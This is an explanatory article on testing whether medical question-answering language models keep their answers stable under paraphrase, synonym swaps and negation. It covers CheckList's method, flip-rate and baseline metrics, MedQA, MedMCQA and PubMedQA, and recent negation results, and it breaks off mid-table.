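# Behavioural testing of medical question answering with negation, synonyms and paraphrase

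## How perturbation tests work, and what medical question answering involves

In medical question answering, a computer program answers questions about health. The questions can come from a licensing exam, a research article or a patient, or be about an image such as a chest X-ray. The program either picks one of several options or writes its answer in free text. Almost all current systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Their developers mostly report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly.

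Behavioural testing checks whether a model's answer holds up when the wording changes, which accuracy does not measure. The tester judges the model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. The main tool is the perturbation, a controlled edit to an input, such as a reworded question, a swapped synonym or an added "not". *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach from software engineering under the name CheckList, with three types of test: simple labelled examples, edits that should leave the answer unchanged, and edits that should change it in a stated direction.

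### What a test score leaves out

Developers normally measure accuracy on a held-out test set, which contains questions they keep out of training. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the resulting score is often too high. Held-out questions tend to come from the same source as the training questions and share their quirks, so a model that has learned those quirks instead of the subject can still score well. A single percentage also doesn't show where the model goes wrong.

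A program's score doesn't always show how well it understands the questions. In PubMedQA, a set of research questions described below, "yes" is the correct answer to 55.2% of the questions that experts labelled, so a program that ignores the questions and always prints "yes" scores 55.2%.

Models may also remember exam questions, since many are on public websites. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models only the answer options of medical exam questions and had them reconstruct the missing question. The best models reconstructed about one in four. On average, a model's multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions it could reconstruct. This suggests that memory helps but does not prove it, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.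 Most correct answers were to questions that the models could not reconstruct, so memory does not account for most of the scores. Some familiarity with the exact wording probably still helps, and rewording the question removes part of that help.

### One question in four versions

Amoxicillin is an antibiotic. It acts on bacteria, influenza is a viral disease, and so the correct answer to "Is amoxicillin effective against influenza?" is no. Three edits of the question look like this:

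| Version | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Is amoxicillin effective against influenza? | No |
| Paraphrase | Does amoxicillin work against the flu? | No |
| Brand-name synonym | Is Amoxil effective against influenza? | No |
| Negation | Is amoxicillin ineffective against influenza? | Yes |

The paraphrase and the brand name are meaning-preserving edits, so the correct answer stays the same. The negation is a meaning-changing edit, which changes the correct answer in a known way. The same medical fact, that amoxicillin does nothing to the influenza virus, makes "no" correct for the original question and "yes" correct for the negated version. A model that associates antibiotics and viruses with the word "no" and overlooks the prefix in "ineffective" gets the original right and the negated version wrong.

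A reader can catch this error without knowing anything about amoxicillin, because "no" to the original question and "no" to the negated version cannot both be right, and neither can "no" to the original and "yes" to the paraphrase. The check only compares two answers with each other, so it works on questions that have no answer key. This matters in medicine, where writing a key takes experts' time. PubMedQA, for example, has about 1,000 questions with expert labels and 61,200 without.

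Comparing a model's answers with each other can miss wrong answers. A model that answers "yes" to the first three versions and "no" to the fourth is consistent but wrong, because it recommends an antibiotic for the flu. A model that answers "no" to everything passes both meaning-preserving edits and fails only the negation. A tester therefore needs both kinds of edit and at least some questions with known answers.

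### Counting the changes

Take $N$ questions. Let $a_i$ be the model's answer to question $i$ as first written and $b_i$ its answer after a meaning-preserving edit. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

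All-variants accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every tested version. With $V$ versions, where $a_{i,v}$ is the answer to version $v$ and $y_{i,v}$ the correct answer to that version:

$$\text{all-variants accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{v=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}[a_{i,v} = y_{i,v}]$$

One wrong version turns the whole product to zero. The correct answer carries the index $v$ because a negated version has a different one.

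The repeat-run baseline is how often the model agrees with itself when it gets the identical question twice. With $a_i'$ for the second answer:

$$\text{repeat-run baseline} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_i']$$

Now an invented set of 100 yes-or-no questions. The model answers 80 correctly. The tester paraphrases all 100 and runs them again:

| | Right after paraphrase | Wrong after paraphrase |
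|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 72 | 8 |
| **Wrong before** | 7 | 13 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, but 15 answers change, so the flip rate is 15%. All-variants accuracy is 72%, eight points below the score a leaderboard would show. Most people would read the one-point drop in accuracy as no effect, because gains and losses nearly cancel in that figure, while the flip rate adds them up.

A drop in accuracy is therefore a common but poor measure on its own. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, a survey by Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), describes testers who rephrase symptoms, misspell words or insert stray clauses and then measure how far accuracy falls. They take a minimal drop as the sign of a robust model, so the invented model passes.

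The flip rate can be larger than the change in accuracy but never smaller, because an answer that stays the same is right both times or wrong both times. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves this for tests that reorder the options of multiple-choice questions, and the same reasoning applies to any edit that preserves meaning. The paper also derives an upper limit on the flip rate. Every flipped question produces at least one wrong answer, so with $K$ versions and an average accuracy of $A$ over all of them, the flip rate is at most $K(1-A)$. For example, a model that averages 95% over two versions can flip on at most 10% of the questions. The average has to include the edited version, so a score of 95% on the original wording alone sets no such limit.

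Across 41 models and 12 general benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models change their answers much less often when the options are reordered (a rank correlation of −0.95). Individual models can still differ greatly from that pattern. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports on a medical vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. The model reached 78.7% accuracy on chest X-ray questions, but 74% of its predictions changed when the questions were reworded. The accuracy figure alone does not show this instability. The two figures are compatible only if the 74% includes any prediction that changed under at least one of several rewordings, or if accuracy was much lower on the reworded questions.

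It also helps to count flips from right answers separately from flips from wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which the tester challenges a model's first answer, defines a flip probability for each. In the invented set, 8 of the 80 answers that were right at first flipped (10%), as did 7 of the 20 that were wrong (35%). The model changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, which looks more like guessing than a firm mistake. The 10% is more worrying for a clinician, because those answers were correct until the question was rephrased.

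All-variants accuracy is closely related to "worst accuracy", which Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) propose in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*. They assessed metrics by relating each one to original performance and to how much answers fluctuate under small prompt changes. Worst accuracy had the strongest association of the metrics they compared.

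### MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Three public question sets recur throughout this research, and they suit different edits.

MedQA comes from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 questions in English, of which 1,273 form the test set. Most describe a patient at length and offer four options. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days, after unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the urine culture is negative. The correct option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The description contains several negations (no visible blood in the urine, no skin lesions, a negative culture), and the diagnosis depends on some of them. Changing the culture from negative to positive changes the case, so a tester may need a physician to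 determine the correct answer to the new version.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger and has shorter questions. It contains about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests, across 21 subjects. The average question has fewer than 13 words. One example is "Which drug is a selective COX 2 inhibitor?", and the answer is celecoxib. A single synonym makes up a large part of such a short question.

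The questions in *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) have the answer yes, no or maybe. They come from research articles whose titles are questions, and the conclusion is removed from each abstract so that the model has to draw it from the results. One question is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?", and the abstract supports a yes. Negating a question swaps yes and no, as in the amoxicillin example, but leaves "maybe" unchanged, which is the answer to 11% of the expert-labelled questions. The set also includes 211,300 artificial training questions, which a program made from article titles that are statements. If the title contained a negation, the program removed it and labelled the question "no"; otherwise it labelled the question "yes". Because 92.8% of the labels are "yes", a model trained on these questions sees few examples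 of any other answer.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The scores in the third column come from the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026.

| Question set | Best model in the original paper | Best of fourteen models, 2026 | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 36.7% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
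| MedMCQA | 47% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| PubMedQA | 68.1% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

MedQA is saturated. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, measured 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. The best MedMCQA scores are still below the expert figure. PubMedQA scores have stopped rising; GPT-4 had already reached 81.2% in 2023. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, call the older medical question sets mostly saturated, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal apply the term only to MedQA. The narrower claim fits their numbers better, but their fourteen models included no Claude or Gemini model, so the best scores may be higher.

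Some benchmark questions are flawed, so a perfect score is not the real ceiling. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to a missing photograph, and a MedMCQA question on the "concentration of tropicamide" that gives no units. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a larger check, in which 18 American primary care physicians reviewed MedQA for missing information, wrong labels and ambiguous questions. Flawed questions also make perturbation tests harder to interpret, because when no option is clearly right, a changed answer may reflect the question rather than the model.

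High scores also depend on the multiple-choice format. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, mean accuracy on the exam questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since some exam questions make little sense without their options, but it is still large for an edit that doesn't change the patient's case.

### What makes a test sound

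A flipped answer is evidence against a model only if the edit changes or preserves the meaning as the tester claims, and the change in the answer exceeds the model's ordinary variation between runs.

Edits to a question can change its meaning by accident. If the tester negates the amoxicillin question as "Is amoxicillin not effective against influenza?", many English speakers would answer "no", meaning "no, it is not", and a grader who expects "yes" would wrongly count a failure. Using "ineffective" avoids this ambiguity. Synonym replacement can also go wrong. A program might replace "influenza" with "*Haemophilus influenzae*", a bacterium that amoxicillin often kills. Someone therefore has to check the edits, or at least find out how much the bad ones affect the results. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* reports such a check on a retrained version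 of its X-ray model, which flipped on 114 of 861 predictions. Ten of the 114 flips came from rewrites that had altered the clinical question or reversed its polarity. Excluding them leaves most of the flip rate intact, but bad edits might account for more of it in a worse set of paraphrases.

Answers can vary even when the question is unchanged, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero removes most of the randomness, but answers can still change because companies update the models they host without notice. Freyer and colleagues put the 1,273 MedQA test questions three times each to 13 "decision models", which return a choice and its probability instead of text. The share of questions with the same answer in all three runs ranged from 92.3% for the least stable model to 100% for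 four of them. One model, JEV, scored 88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%. Its number of correct answers varied by at most four between runs, yet 24 questions got a different answer at least once. Answers can vary more on clinical judgement calls. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 ethical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each, and the median model gave at least nine identical recommendations in 82% of the cases.

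The baseline can change the conclusion. If the invented model changes its answer to 2 of the 100 questions when they are repeated unchanged, the paraphrase accounts for roughly 13 of the 15 flips. If it changes its answer to 12, the paraphrase accounts for about three, and with only 100 questions a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Subtracting the baseline is only an approximation, because the questions whose answers change without an edit are often the same ones whose answers an edit would change.

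The baseline also has to repeat the original question as many times as the test paraphrases it. Suppose a model changes its answer at random on 3% of repeats, at the same rate for every question. A tester who tries five paraphrases and records a flip if any of them changes the answer will find a flip rate of about 14%, even if wording has no effect. Five repeats of the original question, scored the same way, would give about the same rate.

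Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options between runs on M-ARC, a small medical benchmark, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. For Grok 4, the gap was 0.11 with shuffling and 0.02 with the order fixed, so shuffling had a real effect. For GPT-5.1, it was 0.05 with shuffling and 0.03 with the order fixed, so more than half of the model's apparent sensitivity to order was present without shuffling.

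## CheckList: the 2020 tests of sentiment, duplicate-question and reading models

The models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2020 gave much simpler answers than today's chatbots. In one task they only labelled a text as positive, negative or neutral, and in another they only labelled two questions from the website Quora as having the same meaning or not. In the third they copied the answer to a question from a short passage. None of these tasks was medical, but people who test medical models, including on patient notes and clinical trial reports, have since adopted CheckList's design and many of its edits.

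### Metamorphic testing

Most software tests compare a program's output with an answer the tester already knows. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, looked for a way to test programs when nobody knows the answer. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, a person can check that the path exists but can't easily check that no other path is shorter. If every link runs both ways, though, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two points, run the program again and check that the distances match. This check and a similar one on two parts of the path can expose the bug in a faulty program that Chen and colleagues present.

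The outputs can be related in ways other than equality. The amoxicillin question and its negation, for example, should get opposite answers. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, which should return more results for "software" than for "software testing". The tester can check this without knowing the right number for either query.

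Ribeiro and colleagues applied both kinds of relation to language. In their invariance test, an edit should leave the model's output unchanged, as with the swapped points. In their directional expectation test, an edit should move the output in a known direction, as in the search engine example. They added a third type, the minimum functionality test, a set of simple examples with known answers that all check one behaviour. It corresponds to the unit test in programming, which checks one small part of a program at a time.

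### How a tester builds a CheckList

The tester starts with an empty table. Each row is a capability, meaning something a model needs to handle to do its task, and each column is one of the three test types. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, typos and irrelevant additions, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who does what to whom, and logical consistency. The tester tries to think of at least one test for each cell. Some cells stay empty because no sensible test fits.

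Here is one test of each type, with the failure rate of Google's commercial sentiment service:

| Test type | Example | Expected behaviour | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet | Same sentiment as before | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | Sentiment does not become more positive | 34.6% |

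Writing hundreds of such sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList comes with software that fills in templates. The first example in the table comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester supplies a list for each slot: "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation; "love" and "like" for the verb; and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software then produces every combination, which here gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Three lists of twenty entries each would give 8,000.

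The tester can also get words for the lists from a masked language model, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. Ribeiro and colleagues used RoBERTa, and its suggestions for "I really {mask} the flight" include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral words and can reuse the lists in other tests. The software can also combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word relations, to pick only synonyms that suit the sentence.

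A model fails one of CheckList's invariance tests only if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. If the probability that a tweet is positive drops from 52% to 47% after an edit, the label changes but the model still passes. A drop from 60% to 45% is a failure. CheckList's failure rates on these tests are therefore never higher than the share of edits that change the label, and are usually somewhat lower. The margin filters out cases in which the model was close to undecided. A chatbot that returns only text provides no such probability, which is one reason its testers need a repeat-run baseline.

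### Negation in sentiment analysis

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two freely available research models, after training them on a benchmark of labelled sentences from film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on that benchmark and RoBERTa 94.8%.

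The table gives failure rates in per cent. Each figure covers a whole set of sentences built like the example, so Google's service failed on 54.2% of the sentences like "The food is not poor."

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a private aircraft." | Neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | Neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
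| "The food is not poor." | Positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

Accuracy depends heavily on where the negation appears. Most models usually classify a sentence correctly when "not" comes right before the adjective. The three commercial services fail almost every time when the negation comes at the end, or when an unrelated remark, such as one about Tuesday, separates it from "great". They seem to rely on the strongest sentiment word and to account for a negation mainly when it is near that word.

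The very high failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa in the second row are little evidence of how the models handle negation. Both had learned only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the probability of positive fell between one third and two thirds, which rarely happens with models that are nearly always confident. Both models therefore also fail on neutral sentences without negation, as the first row shows. The commercial services do have a neutral label, so comparing the two rows is fair for them. Adding "not" to a neutral sentence raises Amazon's failure rate from 4.8% to 74.2%, although a sentence saying that a plane is not private is still neutral.

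RoBERTa does quite well in the other three rows, so "models fail on simple negation" is too broad a summary even for 2020. RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the end-of-sentence tests, compared with 84.8% for BERT, although it has a similar design and was published only a year later.

The sentiment tests make less use of synonyms. The closest they come to a synonym test is an invariance test that replaces neutral words such as "that" or "the" with other neutral words. Each model failed between 9.4% and 16.2% of the cases.

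### Why the benchmark missed it

Ribeiro and colleagues found some form of negation in 18% of the film-review benchmark's validation sentences, or about 157 of 872. BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly, getting roughly 13 wrong, and RoBERTa classified 93.9% correctly. Anyone who looked at these figures would have concluded that BERT handles negation.

Both results can be true, because a sentence can contain a negation without its label depending on it. In the invented review "The plot does not always make sense, but the film is a delight", a model that skips the "not" still gets the label right because of the word "delight". In "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the label depends entirely on "wasn't". The benchmark measures how often negation causes mistakes in typical film reviews, while the minimum functionality test checks models on sentences where the answer depends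 on the negation alone.

Medical questions vary in how much the answer depends on a negation. A long MedQA case may include "no skin lesions" among a dozen findings that all point to the same diagnosis, so a model that overlooks the "no" can probably still answer correctly. If a one-line question asks which drug is *not* safe in pregnancy, overlooking the "not" is likely to produce a wrong answer. Accuracy on all questions that contain a negation combines both kinds and will usually overstate how well the model understands negation.

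### Synonyms and paraphrases in duplicate questions

In the second task, the model has to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%, both above human accuracy. The failure rates below are again percentages.

| Change | Example pair | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, in a template | "How can I become more vocal?" / "How can I become more outspoken?" | Duplicate | 22.8 | 39.2 |
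| Synonym, in a real pair | "organized" becomes "organised" in one question | Same as before | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Paraphrase | "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" / the same with "Do you think I can" | Duplicate | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Negation | "a person who is not biased" / "a biased person" | Not duplicate | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Negated antonym | "a positive person" / "a person who is not negative" | Duplicate | 81.6 | 88.6 |

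The paraphrase result is the most striking because the edit is so slight. Adding "do you think" does not change the question's meaning, yet BERT classified 69% of such pairs as non-duplicates. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of real pairs and evidently relied on features other than meaning. BERT failed less often on synonyms, whereas RoBERTa failed the synonym templates more often (39.2%) than the paraphrases (25.0%). Both models failed less often when the synonym was in a real question pair than in a template.

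In the last two rows, BERT gave nearly the same mix of answers to two tests whose correct answers are opposite. The correct label for the simple negations is "not duplicate", which BERT gave to 81.4% of the pairs, failing 18.6%. The correct label in the last row is "duplicate", but BERT answered "not duplicate" for 81.6% of the pairs. RoBERTa's perfect score on simple negation looks just as doubtful, since it also rejected 88.6% of the pairs in the last row. A model would produce this pattern if it called two questions different whenever only one of them contained "not". A tester who had run only the simple negations would have concluded that RoBERTa understood them.

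The labels in the last row are disputable, however. A person who is not negative may be neutral, so a careful reader might not call the two questions duplicates. The same objection applies to a related test that treats "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic" as equivalent. BERT failed that test 69.4% of the time and RoBERTa failed it every time. Some of the failures on these tests may be reasonable answers, because the tests are loosely written.

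### Negation in reading comprehension

For the third task, Ribeiro and colleagues used a larger version of BERT, trained on questions about Wikipedia passages. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on the benchmark's F1 measure, which is based on how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

CheckList tested BERT on negation in the passage and, separately, in the question. In one test, the passage reads "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and the question is "Who is a writer?" BERT answered "Aaron", and it failed 67.5% of such cases. In the other test, only the question contains a negation. The passage reads "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question is "Who is not an actor?" BERT answered "Mark", and it failed 100% of these cases.

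Guessing between the two names would fail about half the time. A failure rate of 100% therefore means that the model found the relevant sentence every time but gave the opposite of the right answer, as if the "not" in the question were absent. This is the result closest to medical question answering, where exam questions often take the form "Which of the following is not…"

The 67.5% average depends on the words in the template. With "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question "Who is a doctor?", BERT wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor and the woman was not, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed, and BERT wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. The grammar was the same in all four cases, but BERT mostly followed the stereotype, so whether it seemed to understand the negation depended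 on whether the stereotype matched the correct answer.

BERT also did poorly on antonyms, failing 67.3% of those tests. For example, it answered "Jacob" when given the statement that Jacob is shorter than Kimberly and the question of who is taller.

### The two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether other people could find such errors with CheckList. They first approached the Microsoft team behind the company's sentiment service. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks and its own collections, including one for negation, and customers regularly reported bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. Some tests covered things that were new to Ribeiro and colleagues, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and hidden negation as in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about and said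 it would make CheckList part of its routine.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was no comparison group, so five hours of any new testing might have found bugs too. CheckList's developers helped write the tests, and their paper gives no count of the bugs.

In the second study, eighteen practitioners, eight from industry and ten from universities, each had two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. Six got no help and served as the comparison group, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list plus the templates and word suggestions. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests.

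| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A serious bug is one that the participant rated at least 3 ("worth investigating and fixing") on a five-point scale. Participants may rate their own discoveries generously, so Ribeiro and colleagues had another person rate the bugs too, with almost the same result.

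Most of the benefit came from the list, which raised the number of serious bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. The templates multiplied the number of examples by forty but added only 0.7 more serious bugs, well within the spread between participants. The unaided participants tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and a few cases of who does what to whom, but skipped most of the other capabilities. People seem mainly to need a reminder of what to test. With six people in each group and a single model, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

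### What a failure rate depends on

When the commercial services passed simple fairness tests, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail those particular tests. Later work showed that passing simple negation tests calls for the same caution. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) had the language model GPT-3 propose new tests, which a person accepted or rejected; the accepted tests guided the next proposals. Microsoft's sentiment service had failed 0% of CheckList's plain negated positives, but with the new tool a tester moved step by step from a sentence that the service handled correctly to one that it got badly wrong. The service's confidence that "This is not good" is positive was 0. It rose to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza that began with "I didn't think", to 0.6 for a similar one about escargot,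 and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten experts who tried both tools found about five times as many failures per minute this way as with CheckList. The method deliberately searches for failures, so the number it finds does not measure how often customers encounter them. The results show that a model can have a 0% failure rate on a template and still fail on very similar sentences.

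The failure rate also depends on who writes the templates. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) gave five people the same written guidelines and had each write 18 to 25 templates to test a detector of offensive content. The detector failed 20% of the examples from one person's templates and 38% of those from another's, with the other three in between. Part of that range probably arose because some people wrote more examples for the difficult capabilities than others did. Even so, nobody could say which rate was right. The work took each person between half a day and two days, and Bhatt and colleagues found no clear stopping point.

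A test of 10,000 sentences built from 20 templates is in an important sense closer to a sample of 20 than of 10,000, because sentences from one template tend to pass or fail together. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (one of CheckList's developers) measured how much a template's wording matters in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022). They took seven templates that researchers use to check whether a sentiment model treats men and women differently, and reworded them in 40 ways that kept the content. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the verdict on the model, and in nine of those a significant bias disappeared. They studied gender, but templates for negation have the same weakness, which a tester can reduce by writing several versions of each.

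Templates are easier to check than automatic edits to existing sentences, since a person can read all 20. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, had people judge test cases from four editing programs, including CheckList. The judges rated 44% of the cases as false alarms, in which the edit had changed the right answer and the model was wrongly marked as failing. One program had changed a question about an iPhone that is 100% charged into one about an iPhone that is "100% indicted". The 44% covers all four programs combined, and CheckList's share may well be smaller, because its edits in that study were mild ones such as contractions and changed names.

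Carefully written tests can also contain errors. Racharak and colleagues, who adapted CheckList to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, define their negation test as an edit that reverses the answer. But their example changes "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". The two negatives cancel out and leave the right answer unchanged, so a model that answers correctly would fail. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found that one set of CheckList's own published tests wrongly marked "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates.

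They also found directional expectation tests that a model can hardly fail. One puts "I used to think" before an opinion and requires that the model does not become more confident. BERT's average confidence on the sentiment tests was already 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise, and a low failure rate on such a test means very little.

Finally, someone has to choose which capabilities to test. CheckList's developers drew its ten from their knowledge of language, and they tell testers to add others that suit the task. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose more systematically for *HateCheck*, a similar set of tests for hate speech detectors. They derived 29 behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with people in civil society organisations, and annotators checked the test cases. A medical version could draw on clinicians and patients in the same way. According to *AutoTestForge*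 (2025), later tools that use language models to generate CheckList tests still rely heavily on human work.

### Training on the tests

A developer who sees a model fail 100% of a test will be tempted to add examples of that kind to the training data. Bhatt and colleagues tried this by retraining their detector with examples from one person's templates. Its failure rate on other examples from the same templates fell from 38% to 4%. Its failure rate on the other four people's templates also fell, but usually by less, from 28% to 6% in one case and from 26% to 19% in another. The detector's score on its ordinary benchmark barely changed.

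Luz de Araujo and Roth examined the same question with CheckList's tests for all three tasks. They trained BERT on a mixture of ordinary examples and CheckList examples. Sometimes they left out one kind of test, or a whole capability such as negation, to see whether the model would improve on it anyway. Their score combines the share of tests passed with the result on the ordinary benchmark, and is low if either is low.

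| Task | No CheckList training | Trained on the same kinds of test | Kind of test left out | Whole capability left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

All three models do very well on the kinds of test they were trained on. Much of the gain carries over to new kinds of test in sentiment analysis, but none does in reading comprehension, the task most like medical question answering. A model trained on a published set of tests can therefore pass nearly all of them without improving at anything else. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment. Training on some hate-speech tests helped with related tests but not with whole groups of behaviours left out of training, and results on ordinary tweets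 got worse.

Training on the tests alone did far more damage. The reading model's share of exactly correct answers on its ordinary benchmark fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some models trained this way gave only the first word of the passage, a full stop or an empty answer. Such answers pass an invariance test because they stay the same however the input is edited. A sentiment model trained only on invariance and directional tests failed similarly, labelling 95% of film reviews negative when fewer than half were. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with current methods.

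Ribeiro and Lundberg trained RoBERTa on CheckList examples for six kinds of duplicate question, mixed with ordinary data. The model improved on those six but often got worse on others, and its accuracy on a separate, difficult set of question pairs fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. From one of the six, it learned that "more patient" and "less irritable" mean the same. When they did their own training on such pairs, further testing showed that the model also accepted "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. They corrected such errors by testing again after each round of training and adding the new failures to the next round, which raised accuracy on the difficult set to 53.8%.

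## 2026 tests of general-purpose models with negation and paraphrase

The most extreme result in CheckList was that BERT answered "Who is not an actor?" wrongly in every case. Language models in 2026 do better, but they still often answer short factual questions as if the "not" were missing. They handle paraphrases better than negation, and some of the measured failures come from bad paraphrases.

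*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier negation benchmarks and reports that models from BERT to GPT-3 relied on superficial cues and often failed to tell a negated statement from a positive one. In its own benchmark, the model has to pick the sentence that negates the whole of an original sentence. One of the wrong options negates only a part, as in "She stayed inside because it was not raining". Without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose wrongly about half the time, and more than 70% of its errors were partial negations. Larger models did better.

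### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They took questions from six existing sets: two on facts about real people and places, two that require reasoning about invented people, and two about images. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is a correct answer.

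The score covers only the questions that a model answered correctly without the negation. The model passes if its answer changes when the negation is added, and fails if it repeats its original answer, such as "Madrid".

| Model | Original questions answered correctly (%) | Answer changed under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 |
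| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 |

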